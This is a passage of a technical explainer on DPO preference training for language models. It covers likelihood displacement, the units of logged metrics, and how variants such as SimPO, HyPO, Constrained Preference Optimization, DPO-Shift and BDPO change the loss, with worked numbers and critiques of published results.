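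A sample log in that guide shows why the units are worth checking, because its margin is probably ten times too small. About 8% of the way through the run, the average implicit reward is 0.0536 for chosen responses and 0.0322 for rejected ones. Both are positive, so both kinds of response had gained probability on average. The guide defines the margin as the difference between these rewards, which is 0.0215, but the logged margin is 0.0021. An average margin of 0.0021 would imply a loss of at least 0.692, and the logged loss is 0.684. The code may have multiplied the margin by β twice.

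TRL's documentation describes the logged log-probability metric as the average that the model assigns "to the tokens in the chosen completion", which could mean a total per response or an average per token. A developer can tell which by evaluating the same pairs before and after some training. If the metric is a total, its change equals the average implicit reward divided by β. For example, with β = 0.1 and an average implicit reward of −0.4, a total would fall by 4, while an average per token would fall by only 0.02 for responses of 200 tokens.

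The implicit rewards are harder to interpret if the reference policy changes during training, which TRL allows as an option, because they are then relative to a moving baseline. To detect displacement in such a run, the developer has to compare log-probabilities with those of the original checkpoint.

### Length normalisation and the choice of pairs

The thresholds and the definition of U apply to total log-probabilities, because the DPO loss uses totals. Mixing a per-token margin with a total reference margin gives meaningless results. With a length-normalised loss, which TRL also offers, both margins have to be per token.

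It makes sense to report both versions of ranking accuracy, since each has the weaknesses described earlier. If the two disagree, the next step is to calculate accuracy separately for pairs whose chosen response is longer, shorter or about the same length as the rejected one. Low accuracy only among pairs with longer chosen responses points to an effect of length, but low accuracy among pairs of similar length is harder to dismiss as one.

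The trainer calculates the metrics for each training batch before it updates the policy on that batch, so during the first epoch they describe pairs that the policy has not yet trained on. In a run of one epoch, the training log therefore has no measurements of a pair after the policy has trained on it. To measure displacement over the whole run, the developer has to score the training pairs again at the end.

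A random sample of training pairs is enough for most purposes. Chen and colleagues used 1,000, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points when ranking accuracy is near 50%. A second sample of the same size should come from pairs held out of training. If ranking accuracy rises only on the training pairs, the policy is probably memorising labels. If the chosen responses lose probability in both samples, the drop is unlikely to come only from the effect of each training pair's update on its own responses.

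Held-out pairs are an incomplete test because they usually come from the same source as the training data and share its labelling errors. They also contain only texts that someone else chose, so measurements on pairs cannot directly detect probability moving to a response that appears in neither the training pairs nor the held-out pairs.

### Sampling from the trained model

The developer has to sample responses from the model to find where the probability went. An exact response with a log-probability of −120 has a probability of about 10⁻⁵², so no practical number of samples would contain it before or after training. Sampling can only show how often the model produces responses of a certain kind, such as refusals or correct solutions. In the refusal experiment, for example, the log-probabilities showed only that the original refusals had become less likely, while the sampled responses showed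 that the model had shifted to harmful answers.

The sampling temperature and the number of samples both affect what such a test can find. Razin and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which favours probable tokens more strongly than a temperature of 1 does. This is reasonable if the model will be used at 0.7, but the test can miss responses that are rare at that temperature and more common at a higher one. If a model produces one kind of harmful answer 1% of the time, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

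Scoring the samples under both models also gives an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is the average difference between the two log-probabilities. The samples with the largest differences gained the most probability. A reader can judge directly whether the displacement was benign by reading a few dozen of them, without a predefined list of good and bad categories.

The prompts should cover more than the subject of the training data. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports on models trained with a length-normalised DPO loss and an extra term that keeps the chosen responses probable. The chosen responses' implicit reward stayed flat, but the models became worse at tasks other than the one they were trained for. Monitoring the chosen responses would have missed this decline. The study did not include training without the extra term, so it cannot show whether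 displacement would have made the decline worse.

Sampling only the final model can also miss temporary problems, such as OLMo-1B's brief shift towards the opposite answer. A developer who samples from several checkpoints can catch these and stop at the one that writes the best responses, even if a later checkpoint has a lower loss.

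## Changing the reference policy's part in the loss

DPO can leave a pair in the wrong order because it measures progress from the reference margin, however wrong that margin is. Most remedies keep the logistic loss and change the starting point. For one pair they have the form

loss = −log σ( β (δ_θ − t) )

where t is a target margin. DPO sets t = δ_ref. A higher target keeps the gradient weight, σ(−β(δ_θ − t)), large for longer. If the labels vary, it also raises the optimal margin, which becomes t + Δr/β.

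Suppose β is 0.1 and two 200-token responses have reference log-probabilities of −250 (chosen) and −200 (rejected), so δ_ref is −50. The table compares several targets for this pair. The last column uses the same simplified model of training time as before, in which a pair with a constant weight of 1 would take 5 units to flip.

| Loss | Target t | Weight at the start | Weight when the order flips | Time to flip |
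|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −50 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 152 |
| DPO with 0.5 subtracted inside σ | −45 | 0.62 | 0.011 | 94 |
| Reference margin halved | −25 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 17 |
| Reference margin removed, or clipped at zero | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| Clipped at zero, plus a margin of 10 | 10 | 0.998 | 0.73 | 5.4 |

None of these losses prevents displacement, because they all depend on the policy only through δ_θ.

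### Removing or scaling the reference margin

SimPO removes the reference policy and divides each log-probability by the response's length, L_c or L_r:

loss = −log σ( β [ log π_θ(y_c | x)/L_c − log π_θ(y_r | x)/L_r − m ] )

The constant m is a target margin per token. In the example, the log-probabilities per token are −1.25 and −1.00, a margin of −0.25. With β = 10 and m = 0.1, the pair's weight starts at 0.97 and is still 0.73 when the order flips. β has to be larger here because margins per token are small. The two responses are equally long, so the raw and length-normalised rankings flip at the same time.

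Removing the reference also lowers the starting weight of pairs that were already in the right order. With t = 0 and β = 0.1, a pair with a reference margin of +20 starts with a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.5 under DPO. Training therefore concentrates on misranked pairs, but the loss no longer keeps the policy near the reference policy. Yuan and colleagues argue that this makes training less robust, though their benchmark results give only mixed support. SimPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for every model they tried, but on the largest, Mistral-Nemo with 12 billion parameters, it had a lower raw win rate (46.4% against 49.2%).

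Chen and colleagues' scaled loss sets t = γδ_ref, which allows any compromise between the two. In the example, halving the reference margin shortens the time to flip from 152 to 17. It also raises the loss at which the pair flips from −log σ(βc) to −log σ(βγc), which is from 0.0067 to 0.079. But γ applies to every pair, so a value that shrinks a bad reference margin shrinks a good one by the same factor.

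### Updating the reference policy

Trust-Region DPO (TR-DPO), a method by Gorbatovski and colleagues, updates the reference policy during training to keep it close to the current policy. The simplest way is to copy the policy's weights into the reference at intervals. Each copy resets every relative margin to zero and every gradient weight to 0.5.

If a copy happened each time the example pair had gained 10 units, the pair would need five stages of 2.7 time units each, or 13.6 in total instead of 152. Real updates follow a schedule for the whole model, so few pairs would get this timing.

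Updating the reference policy also changes the optimum that training moves toward. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, DPO's optimum is 10 units above the reference margin, or −40 for this pair. If each stage reached its optimum, six stages would take the margin from −50 to +10, and further stages would keep widening it. A 73% majority would eventually have the same effect as a nearly unanimous one. The KL penalty would apply only to the distance from the latest reference policy, so the policy could move far from the original model.

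In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, TR-DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO from all four starting models. It beat SimPO on the two Llama models and lost to it on the two Mistral models. These win rates do not measure how many preference pairs the updates put in the right order.

### Clipping the reference margin

HyPO changes the target only for pessimistic pairs:

loss = −log σ( β (δ_θ − max(0, δ_ref)) )

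This loss is the same as the DPO loss if the reference policy already favours the chosen response. Otherwise, the target is zero. The gradient weight is therefore always the larger of the weights that DPO and a loss without a reference would give.

HyPO's optimal margin, unlike RLHF's, is also always positive when the majority prefers the chosen response. In the earlier example with two possible responses, a reference margin of −15 and a reward gap of 1, the optimum is +10 for HyPO and −5 for RLHF. At a margin of +10, the policy earns almost the full reward of 1, but the KL penalty is 1.5, so it scores about −0.5 on the RLHF objective, below the untrained model's score of zero. Using HyPO therefore means choosing to disregard the reference margin on such pairs.

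The fairest test is the controlled run by Yuan and colleagues described earlier, in which clipping alone raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% with DPO to 60.4% with HyPO. HyPO's answers also beat DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, which matches DPO's ranking accuracy only by coincidence. The two runs took 7.1 and 7.2 hours.

This is good evidence that clipping helps, though some of the gain may come from larger training steps. Clipping raises the gradient weight on pessimistic pairs without lowering it on any others, so HyPO takes larger steps overall than DPO at the same learning rate. The increase is modest at the β of 0.01 used here, where the example pair would start with a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.5. Still, a DPO run with a slightly higher learning rate would show how much of the gain comes from step size.

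HyPO's main results come from a different setup, which replaces the usual reference policy with a model of the same architecture already trained with SimPO and adds a margin of 10 to every target. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | TR-DPO | HyPO with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 22.6% | 27.3% | 24.9% | 32.8% |
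| Mistral-7B, instruct | 35.1% | 38.4% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 24.3% | 30.7% | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 40.9% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 49.5% |

Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across their main results. Clipping accounts for only part of that improvement. On the Llama base model, for example, it accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points gained.

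An ablation also removed the additions one at a time and averaged the effect over raw and length-controlled win rates for both Llama models. The full recipe was 8.9 points ahead of DPO. Removing the margin reduced that lead by 1.5 points, returning to the ordinary reference policy reduced it by 4.1, and doing both reduced it by 4.2. Clipping alone therefore accounted for about 4.7 points of the lead, and the stronger reference for most of the rest. The ablation lacks a DPO run with the same stronger reference, which would show whether clipping still helps when the reference is good.

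### Adding a margin

Constrained Preference Optimization starts from a changed RLHF objective. Yang and colleagues add a term that rewards the policy for ranking the training pairs correctly:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) + k × average of δ_θ over the pairs

The coefficient k sets the strength of the new term. The derivative of log π with respect to π is 1/π, so setting the derivative of the objective to zero brings inverse probabilities into the result:

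Δr = β(δ* − δ_ref) − k [ 1/π*(y_c | x) + 1/π*(y_r | x) ]

Here π* is the best policy and δ* its margin. Yang and colleagues then substitute the reference policy's probabilities for the unknown ones, because a margin that depended on the policy in training would change the loss at every step. The result is

loss = −log σ( β(δ_θ − δ_ref) − k [ 1/π_ref(y_c | x) + 1/π_ref(y_r | x) ] )

A large enough k provably makes the optimal margin positive for every pair. DPO already has this property when labels never vary, so the guarantee matters only when judges disagree.

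The derivation is flawed because the new objective has no maximum for any positive k. As the probability of a rejected response approaches zero, its log-probability goes to minus infinity, so δ_θ grows without limit, while the KL penalty for abandoning a single response stays finite. The objective can therefore be made arbitrarily large by making one rejected response improbable enough. In their proofs, Yang and colleagues assume that the objective is strictly concave and has a unique optimum, but the term −k log π(y_r | x) is convex. The loss is still usable, and the experiments can test it as DPO with an added margin, but its link to constrained RLHF is weak.

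### How large is the margin?

A more practical difficulty is that the inverse probabilities can be extremely large. A response with a log-probability of −250 has an inverse probability of about 10¹⁰⁸. With k = 0.25, the value that Yang and colleagues use, the example pair would need a relative margin of about 10¹⁰⁹ to offset the added term. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot store the inverse probability of a response whose log-probability is below about −89.

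The accuracy condition in their appendix, which Yang and colleagues call mild, fails for the same reason. It requires k to be at most β times the smallest reference probability in the data, divided by 2e, and usually much less. At β = 0.1, a single response with a reference log-probability of −120 limits k to about 10⁻⁵⁴.

A margin that large would fix every gradient weight at 1, regardless of k. Yet in the paper's sensitivity test, the length-controlled win rate rose with k, from 26.3% at k = 0.15 to 32.6% at 0.20 and 34.0% at 0.25. Unless these differences are noise between runs, the experiments must have used a much smaller margin than the formula gives.

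The paper describes the margin in ways that do not agree:

- The training algorithm contains the full inverse probabilities, and a remark in the appendix recommends them for practical use.
- Another appendix replaces them with one constant for the whole dataset and calls this the most practical form.
- A theorem that relates the method to hinge losses has a target of δ_ref + 2k/β, which is what the formula gives if both responses have a probability of 1.

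The conference poster by Yang and colleagues shows the margin only as a symbol.

If the margin is a constant 2k, then k = 0.25 subtracts 0.5 inside the logistic function. At β = 0.1 this raises every target by 5 units, the case shown in the second row of the first table. The example pair flips in 94 time units instead of 152, and an optimum of −40 becomes −35. At β = 0.01 the same constant raises the target by 50, which puts it at zero. An average probability per token would also give a manageable number, about 1.6 for this pair. Nobody can tell which pairs the method was able to correct without knowing which version produced the results.

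The constant version closely resembles HyPO's extra margin. Both raise the target of every pair by the same amount, including pairs that the reference policy ranks correctly.

### Results for Constrained Preference Optimization

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with their method and nine others. The table shows results for three of them on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user queries that also uses a model as the judge.

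| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | 90% interval for Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 13.5% | 19.2% | 17.8% to 20.7% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% | 27.2% to 30.4% |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% | 27.3% to 32.3% |
| Constrained Preference Optimization | 26.6% | 32.6% | 30.7% to 35.0% |

On Arena-Hard, the interval for Constrained Preference Optimization lies just above DPO's but overlaps with SimPO's. On AlpacaEval 2, it leads DPO by 1.5 points and SimPO by 0.7, but no intervals are given. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, its strict accuracy was 35.1%, compared with 34.0% for DPO. The gains over DPO are small, and the evidence for a gain over SimPO is weak.

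All these win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are low for this starting model. Yuan and colleagues report 40.9% for DPO and 46.0% for SimPO with the same judge, though they used a different set of UltraFeedback responses. Both methods score lower here by a similar amount, so the two groups may have generated or scored the answers differently. The baselines may also have been poorly tuned.

The advantage over DPO is much larger when the reference policy is bad. The next table gives results for deliberately worsened reference policies. GPT-4.1 judged these answers because the original judge was no longer available, so the figures are not comparable with the ones above.

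| Share of data used to worsen the reference | DPO | Constrained Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 34.0% |
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

Constrained Preference Optimization leads by 8 to 12 points in each row. Yang and colleagues describe it as robust, but it lost 6 points under the mildest corruption and almost 10 under the strongest. DPO's decline was not steady, and without its win rate from the undamaged reference under the same judge, we cannot tell whether it lost more or less.

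### Clipping and the hard-constraint version

A comparison with clipping has the same gap. Yang and colleagues trained a model with the reference margin clipped at zero, as in HyPO's loss, and it reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, against 34.0% for Constrained Preference Optimization. They conclude that their margin does more than prevent negative targets. But the table has no row for DPO, so it doesn't show whether clipping helped, harmed or made no difference. Their sensitivity test starts at k = 0.10, but a run at k = 0 would have been DPO and provided the missing comparison.

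The size of the lead also depends on k. Yang and colleagues tried seven values of k on AlpacaEval 2 and used the best one for this comparison. At k = 0.10 and k = 0.15, their method was only about 2.5 points ahead of clipping.

This comparison has an awkward implication for the second method in their paper, E-CPOC (Conservative Explicitly Constrained Preference Optimization). It starts from RLHF with a hard constraint, which requires every pair's absolute margin to be at least some positive number a. Its loss is

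loss = −log σ( β (δ_θ − δ_ref − Φ) ), with Φ = (1/τ) log(1 + exp(τ(a − δ_ref)))

The constant τ controls smoothness. When τ is large, Φ is close to the larger of 0 and a − δ_ref, so the target, δ_ref + Φ, is close to the larger of δ_ref and a. For the example pair with a = 10, the target is 10, as in the last row of the first table.

HyPO has the same target if its clipping threshold is a instead of zero. Yuan and colleagues also give a smooth version of HyPO, which is identical to E-CPOC for every value of τ because log(1 + eˢ) − log(1 + e⁻ˢ) = s. Two groups therefore derived the same loss, one by clipping a misleading number and the other by solving a constrained optimisation problem.

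Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested E-CPOC. Given the identity, HyPO's controlled run is indirect evidence for E-CPOC, as is a test by Yuan and colleagues in which performance was stable for thresholds around zero. Yang and colleagues' clipped baseline is evidence against E-CPOC, because that baseline is E-CPOC with *a* close to zero and τ very large. If clipping is as weak as their comparison suggests, E-CPOC with a small margin should be weak too.

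Yang and colleagues recommend that a be at least the reference policy's largest error in the dataset. In the data that Chen and colleagues used, one pair had an error of 458. With a = 458, any pair whose reference margin was below 458 would have a target of about 458. The reference policy would have almost no role, and a single long or mislabelled pair would determine the target for all the others.

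The claim that E-CPOC is equivalent to constrained RLHF also needs qualification. Yang and colleagues prove that E-CPOC's optimal margin is at least as large as that of constrained RLHF. With a reference margin of −15, a reward gap worth 10 units and a = 2, constrained RLHF has an optimal margin of 2, which just meets the constraint. E-CPOC's is 12, because its loss adds the reward gap to a target that already satisfies the constraint.

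### A penalty on a third response

Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, leaves the DPO loss alone and adds a second one. The method's name is DPOP, but it has nothing to do with DPO-Positive. Before training, the reference policy writes its own answer to each prompt by always choosing the most probable next token. While the policy ranks a pair wrongly, an extra loss pushes down the probability of that answer:

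loss = DPO loss + λ × max(0, −δ_θ) × penalty

penalty = −(2/b) log σ( −b × (average log-probability per token of the reference's answer) − g )

λ, b and g are constants. The factor max(0, −δ_θ) makes the penalty proportional to the size of the ranking error and turns it off once the order is correct. Training treats this factor as a fixed number at each step, so it has no gradient of its own.

For the example pair, the factor starts at 50. Suppose the reference's answer has 200 tokens and an average log-probability of −0.3, and that λ, b and g are all 1, as in Sun's best run with Llama. The downward push on that answer's log-probability is then 0.33, while DPO's push on each response in the pair is 0.05 at β = 0.1, so at first the policy mostly learns to avoid the reference's answer.

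But the penalty includes neither response of the pair, so DPO's gradient weight on the pair is unchanged and shrinks as early as before. The penalty can affect how the model ranks the two responses only indirectly, through shared parameters or by taking probability from the reference's answer, though that probability may go to any other response. Sun reports win rates and response lengths but not ranking accuracy, so it is unclear whether the method corrects more pairs than DPO does.

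Win rates did improve on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 46.4%, compared with 41.8% for DPO and 44.0% for SimPO. For Gemma-2-9B-IT it was 78.2%, compared with 66.9% for DPO and 73.1% for SimPO. However, Sun ranked the settings by their results on the same benchmark, which favours a method with three extra constants to tune. The fifth-best setting for Llama scored 43.5%, slightly below SimPO.

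The form of the penalty also matters. A simpler penalty that lowers the probability of each token in the reference model's answer left Llama at 41.4%, slightly worse than DPO. Sun also compared four ways of scaling the penalty with the ranking error, but all four applied it only to misranked pairs. Penalising every pair would have shown whether the gain depends on the ranking. If it does not, the method may work because it moves the policy away from the reference model's typical answers. Sun notes that the reference model's answer may be acceptable and that future work should find out when it should be penalised.

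### When the label is wrong

All these methods treat a pessimistic pair as an error of the reference policy. When the label is wrong and the reference policy is right, as sometimes happens, they push the model harder towards the worse response. If the example pair is mislabelled, DPO takes 152 time units to rank the worse response first, and most runs end long before that, whereas clipping takes 6. The weak gradient that keeps DPO from correcting the reference policy also protects it from bad labels. Under DPOP, a mislabelled pair brings a penalty on the reference model's own answer, which may well be good.

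How often this happens depends on the reference policy. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong. If the reference policy ranks the better response first half the time, close to the rate measured above, pessimistic pairs are mislabelled no more often than others. If it is right 80% of the time, its rankings contradict 180 correct labels and 80 wrong ones among 1,000 pairs, so 31% of the pessimistic pairs are mislabelled. Overriding the reference therefore does little harm when its likelihoods are only weakly related to quality, and more harm as the reference improves. HyPO's full recipe combines clipping with a stronger reference, so it is more exposed to this problem than clipping with a weaker one.

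To limit this risk, Yuan and colleagues suggest adaptive thresholds as future work, and Yang and colleagues suggest a smaller k for data that developers trust less. Both require some knowledge of which labels are doubtful, which the reference margin alone can't provide. A second judge could provide it by relabelling the pessimistic pairs before training, starting with those with the most negative margins.

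## Keeping the chosen response probable

A higher target margin does not stop the chosen response from losing probability, because the loss stays the same when both responses' log-probabilities fall by the same amount. A loss that prevents this displacement must depend on the log-probabilities themselves as well as on their difference. The alternative is to keep the DPO loss and change the preference pairs.

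### One step on a falling pair

Let u_c and u_r be the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses since training began. The DPO loss is then −log σ(β(u_c − u_r)). In the first example, the chosen response's log-probability fell from −120 to −125 and the rejected response's fell from −110 to −121, so u_c = −5 and u_r = −11. Suppose a developer keeps β = 0.1 but uses a different loss for the next small step.

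A loss that depends only on these two log-probabilities moves the parameters along a·g_c − b·g_r. Here g_c and g_r are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a is the upward push on the chosen response and b is the downward push on the rejected one. With the gradients used earlier to explain entanglement (lengths 3 and 5, inner product 12), the log-probabilities change at these rates:

- chosen response: 9a − 12b
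- rejected response: 12a − 25b

DPO has a = b, so the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fall. The chosen response becomes more probable only if a is more than 1.33 times b, and the margin grows only if a is less than 4.33 times b. These limits differ from pair to pair, but most losses use the same settings for every pair.

### Adding a term for the chosen response

DPO-Positive adds a penalty inside the logistic function when the chosen response is less probable than it was under the reference policy. In the form that *Rethinking DPO* gives, the loss is

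loss = −log σ( β [ u_c − u_r − λ max(0, −u_c) ] )

While u_c is negative, the bracket equals (1 + λ)u_c − u_r, so a is 1 + λ times b. A simpler option is to add a supervised loss on the chosen response, as Pang, Yuan and colleagues did in their reasoning experiments:

loss = −log σ( β (u_c − u_r) ) − α log π_θ(y_c | x)

This increases a by the constant α. The last three columns below show how fast each quantity changes, per unit of learning rate.

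| Loss | a | b | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.035 | 0.035 | −0.11 | −0.46 | +0.35 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 1 | 0.095 | 0.048 | +0.29 | −0.05 | +0.33 |
| DPO with supervised loss, α = 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.035 | −0.02 | −0.34 | +0.32 |
| DPO with supervised loss, α = 1 | 1.035 | 0.035 | +8.9 | +11.5 | −2.6 |

For this pair, DPO-Positive raises the chosen response's probability at any λ above 1/3, but the margin shrinks if λ is above 3.3. Once the probability is back at its reference value, the penalty disappears and the ordinary DPO gradient can push the probability down again. DPO-Positive therefore tends to hold such a response near its starting probability. This fits a toy experiment in *Rethinking DPO* with four prompts and four possible responses to each, in which the chosen response for one prompt finished with almost exactly its original probability.

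Protecting the chosen response does not guarantee that the model ranks responses correctly. In the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues, comparisons between responses 1 and 3 make response 1 overtake the better response 2, and DPO-Positive doesn't prevent this. Response 1 gains probability, so comparisons in which judges chose it incur no penalty. Comparisons in which they chose response 3 do incur one, because response 3 becomes slightly less probable. But for small θ that penalty grows with the square of θ, so its slope is zero at the starting point. The best θ therefore stays positive whatever the value of λ, which means the penalty can shrink the reversal but not remove it.

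The supervised loss makes it necessary to choose α, which is difficult. For the falling pair, the chosen response becomes more probable if α is above about 0.012, and the margin grows if α is below about 0.12. Both limits are proportional to the gradient weight w, which shrinks as the relative margin widens. If the geometry of the gradients stays the same, a fixed α that starts between these limits will eventually exceed the upper one, and the supervised loss will dominate.

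*Rethinking DPO* raises the same objection, noting that with β = 0.1 and α = 1 the supervised push on the chosen response is at least ten times DPO's. This is true if the supervised loss uses the response's total log-probability. But supervised training usually averages over tokens, and α = 1 then contributes only 0.01 for a 100-token response, as in the third row of the table. Two developers who both report α = 1 may therefore be using supervised pushes of very different strengths.

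To test the effect of prolonged training, Cho and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. Under plain DPO, the chosen and rejected responses both became less probable. With the supervised loss, the probability of the chosen responses approached 100% and the policy moved far from the reference policy. DPO-Positive made the chosen responses more probable while keeping the policy much closer to the reference. A normal run is far shorter than 100 epochs, so these results mostly show the eventual effect of each loss.

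Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, use the supervised loss as a constraint. Their method splits the model into a backbone and a small adapter, and it requires the backbone to stay close to the lowest supervised loss it can reach given the current adapter. The objective is

DPO loss + λ (supervised loss − lowest supervised loss) + γ max(0, ‖g_r‖ − ‖g_c‖)

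Before each update, the algorithm trains a copy of the backbone for several steps to estimate the lowest supervised loss. This makes the method slower than DPO, and the last term requires further computation because its gradient involves second derivatives.

That last term protects the chosen response. The inner product of two gradients cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so if g_r is no longer than g_c, a small DPO step on the pair cannot lower the chosen response's probability. For the falling pair, g_r has length 5 and g_c has length 3, so the penalty is 2γ. Jian and colleagues describe the term as a safeguard against a rise in the rejected response's probability, but their bound guarantees a fall in that probability only when g_r is the longer gradient.

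On GSM8K, their method reached 49.3% with Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 44.3% after supervised training alone and 35.4% after supervised training followed by DPO. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.2-1B were 54.4%, 50.5% and 49.6%. These comparisons do not show how much of the gain came from the two-level structure and how much from continued training on correct solutions.

### Weakening the push on the rejected response

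DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ( β (u_c − f u_r) )

If both responses lose one unit of log-probability, the quantity in brackets falls by 1 − f, so the loss rises. The level of the two responses now matters, though only slightly when f is close to 1. Bounded DPO (BDPO), the method proposed in *Rethinking DPO*, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities. If λ is the policy's share of the mixture, the loss becomes

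loss = −log σ( β [ u_c − log(λ exp(u_r) + 1 − λ) ] )

| Loss | a | b | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 0.037 | 0.035 | −0.09 | −0.43 | +0.34 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.024 | +0.15 | −0.02 | +0.17 |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.000001 | +0.55 | +0.73 | −0.18 |

DPO-Shift raises the probability of this chosen response only if f is below 0.75, and at f = 0.5 the margin grows half as fast as under DPO. Yang, Jiang and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off for a single small step. After that step, the chosen response's log-probability differs from its value under DPO by an amount proportional to (1 − f)⟨g_c, g_r⟩, and a smoothed measure of reward accuracy differs by an amount proportional to (1 − f)(⟨g_c, g_r⟩ − ‖g_r‖²). They computed both quantities on UltraFeedback's test pairs for a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. The first was positive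 for 71.4% of the pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%, so on most pairs a smaller f makes the chosen response more probable but the margin smaller.

With f = 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text. When f is above 1, the formula makes the loss fall whenever both responses lose the same amount of log-probability, so training can keep reducing the loss by making both responses less likely.

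On held-out chosen responses, DPO-Shift with f = 0.95 had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so tokens were on average about four times less probable under DPO than under DPO-Shift. This is strong evidence that a small change in f can reduce displacement considerably, even though a single step with f = 0.95 looks almost the same as a DPO step.

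The evidence for better answers is weaker. Yang, Jiang and colleagues tried 16 settings, some with a fixed f and others with an f that changed during training. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored by a model, 7 of the 16 beat DPO with Llama-3-8B and 3 with Qwen2-7B. DPO-Shift did better in direct comparisons with DPO, but the judge saw the dataset's chosen response and considered how close each answer was to it, which favours a method designed to keep chosen responses probable. Yang, Jiang and colleagues report reward accuracy but not ranking accuracy, so it is unclear how many wrongly ordered pairs the method corrects.

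BDPO gives a firmer guarantee. The logarithm in its loss cannot go below log(1 − λ), however far the rejected response's probability falls. If training starts at the reference policy and the pair's loss never rises, the bracket stays at or above zero, so u_c is at least log(1 − λ). At λ = 0.5, the chosen response can therefore lose at most half its probability. Training with BDPO on this pair alone would never have brought u_c to −5, but a full run still could, because updates on other pairs can raise this pair's loss.

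The same floor limits how far BDPO can correct a wrong order. Relative to the push on the chosen response, the push on the rejected one starts at half its DPO value, drops to about 5% after the rejected response has fallen 3 units, and almost disappears by 11. In the table, the rejected response gains more than the chosen one, although the downward push would return if the rejected response's probability rose back to near its reference value. To correct a pair with an error of 50, the chosen response would have to gain most of those 50 units, unless training on other pairs lowered the rejected one.

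For a single pair, *Rethinking DPO* proves that BDPO's optimum gives the chosen response a probability of 1. A language model that reached this optimum would rank the pair correctly but would always answer the prompt with the same text, though the paper treats the optimum as ideal.

The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5 models after training on UltraFeedback (for IFEval) or UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset (for GSM8K).

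| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3% | 72.7% | 27.5% |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5% | 72.5% | 29.0% |
| DPO with supervised loss | 26.0% | 73.5% | 26.9% |
| BDPO | 27.2% | 74.3% | 30.0% |

BDPO leads in every column, but each figure comes from one training run. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so a score near 30% has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, which is larger than BDPO's lead over DPO-Positive. Adding the supervised loss gave a slightly lower GSM8K score than plain DPO here, whereas it added 11 points in the experiments by Pang, Yuan and colleagues. The models, data and training procedures also differ, so α may not be the only reason the results differ.

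### Giving the margin a finite target

Reward distillation, the remedy of Fisch and colleagues, replaces the labels with scores from a separate reward model. If Δr is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, the loss is

loss = [ Δr − β (u_c − u_r) ]²

IPO is the special case in which Δr is the same for every pair. Distillation stops widening the margin once it has grown by Δr/β, so it avoids the infinite margins that minimise DPO's loss when labels never vary. But a still equals b, and lowering the log-probabilities of both responses by the same amount still leaves the loss unchanged. Distillation therefore limits how long a pair can cause displacement, but doesn't change the direction of that displacement.

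Fisch and colleagues propose a "pessimistic" version that adds γ × KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) to control the level as well. This divergence grows when the policy gives low probability to responses that the reference policy would produce. In their theoretical analysis, they approximate the added term, up to a constant, by −γ times the sum of the pair's two log-probabilities, which pushes up the probability of both responses. For DPO, this gives a = βw + γ and b = βw − γ.

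| Loss | a | b | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, Δr = 1 | 0.080 | 0.080 | −0.24 | −1.04 | +0.80 |
| Pessimistic DPO, γ = 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.025 | +0.10 | −0.09 | +0.19 |
| Proximalised preference optimisation, η = 2/3 | 0.048 | 0.010 | +0.30 | +0.31 | −0.01 |
| SquaredPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A finite target can leave a pair in the wrong order permanently. Distillation has the same optimal margin as RLHF with the same rewards, so the earlier pair with an error of 15 would again end with a margin of −5. Pessimistic DPO with γ = 0.01 stops lowering the rejected response's probability once the relative margin reaches about 22.

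Fisch and colleagues tested robustness to biased data. They relabelled pairs of Reddit summaries with an "oracle" reward model, then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The distilled policies earned higher oracle rewards than DPO and IPO when the longer summary won half the time or less. Pessimistic DPO without distillation gave no such benefit. On ordinary helpfulness data the gain was small. A policy distilled from several reward models beat DPO in 49.7% of comparisons and lost in 46.9%. These experiments measured rewards and win rates, so they provide little evidence about displacement. Distillation also requires training one or more reward models and scoring the data once.

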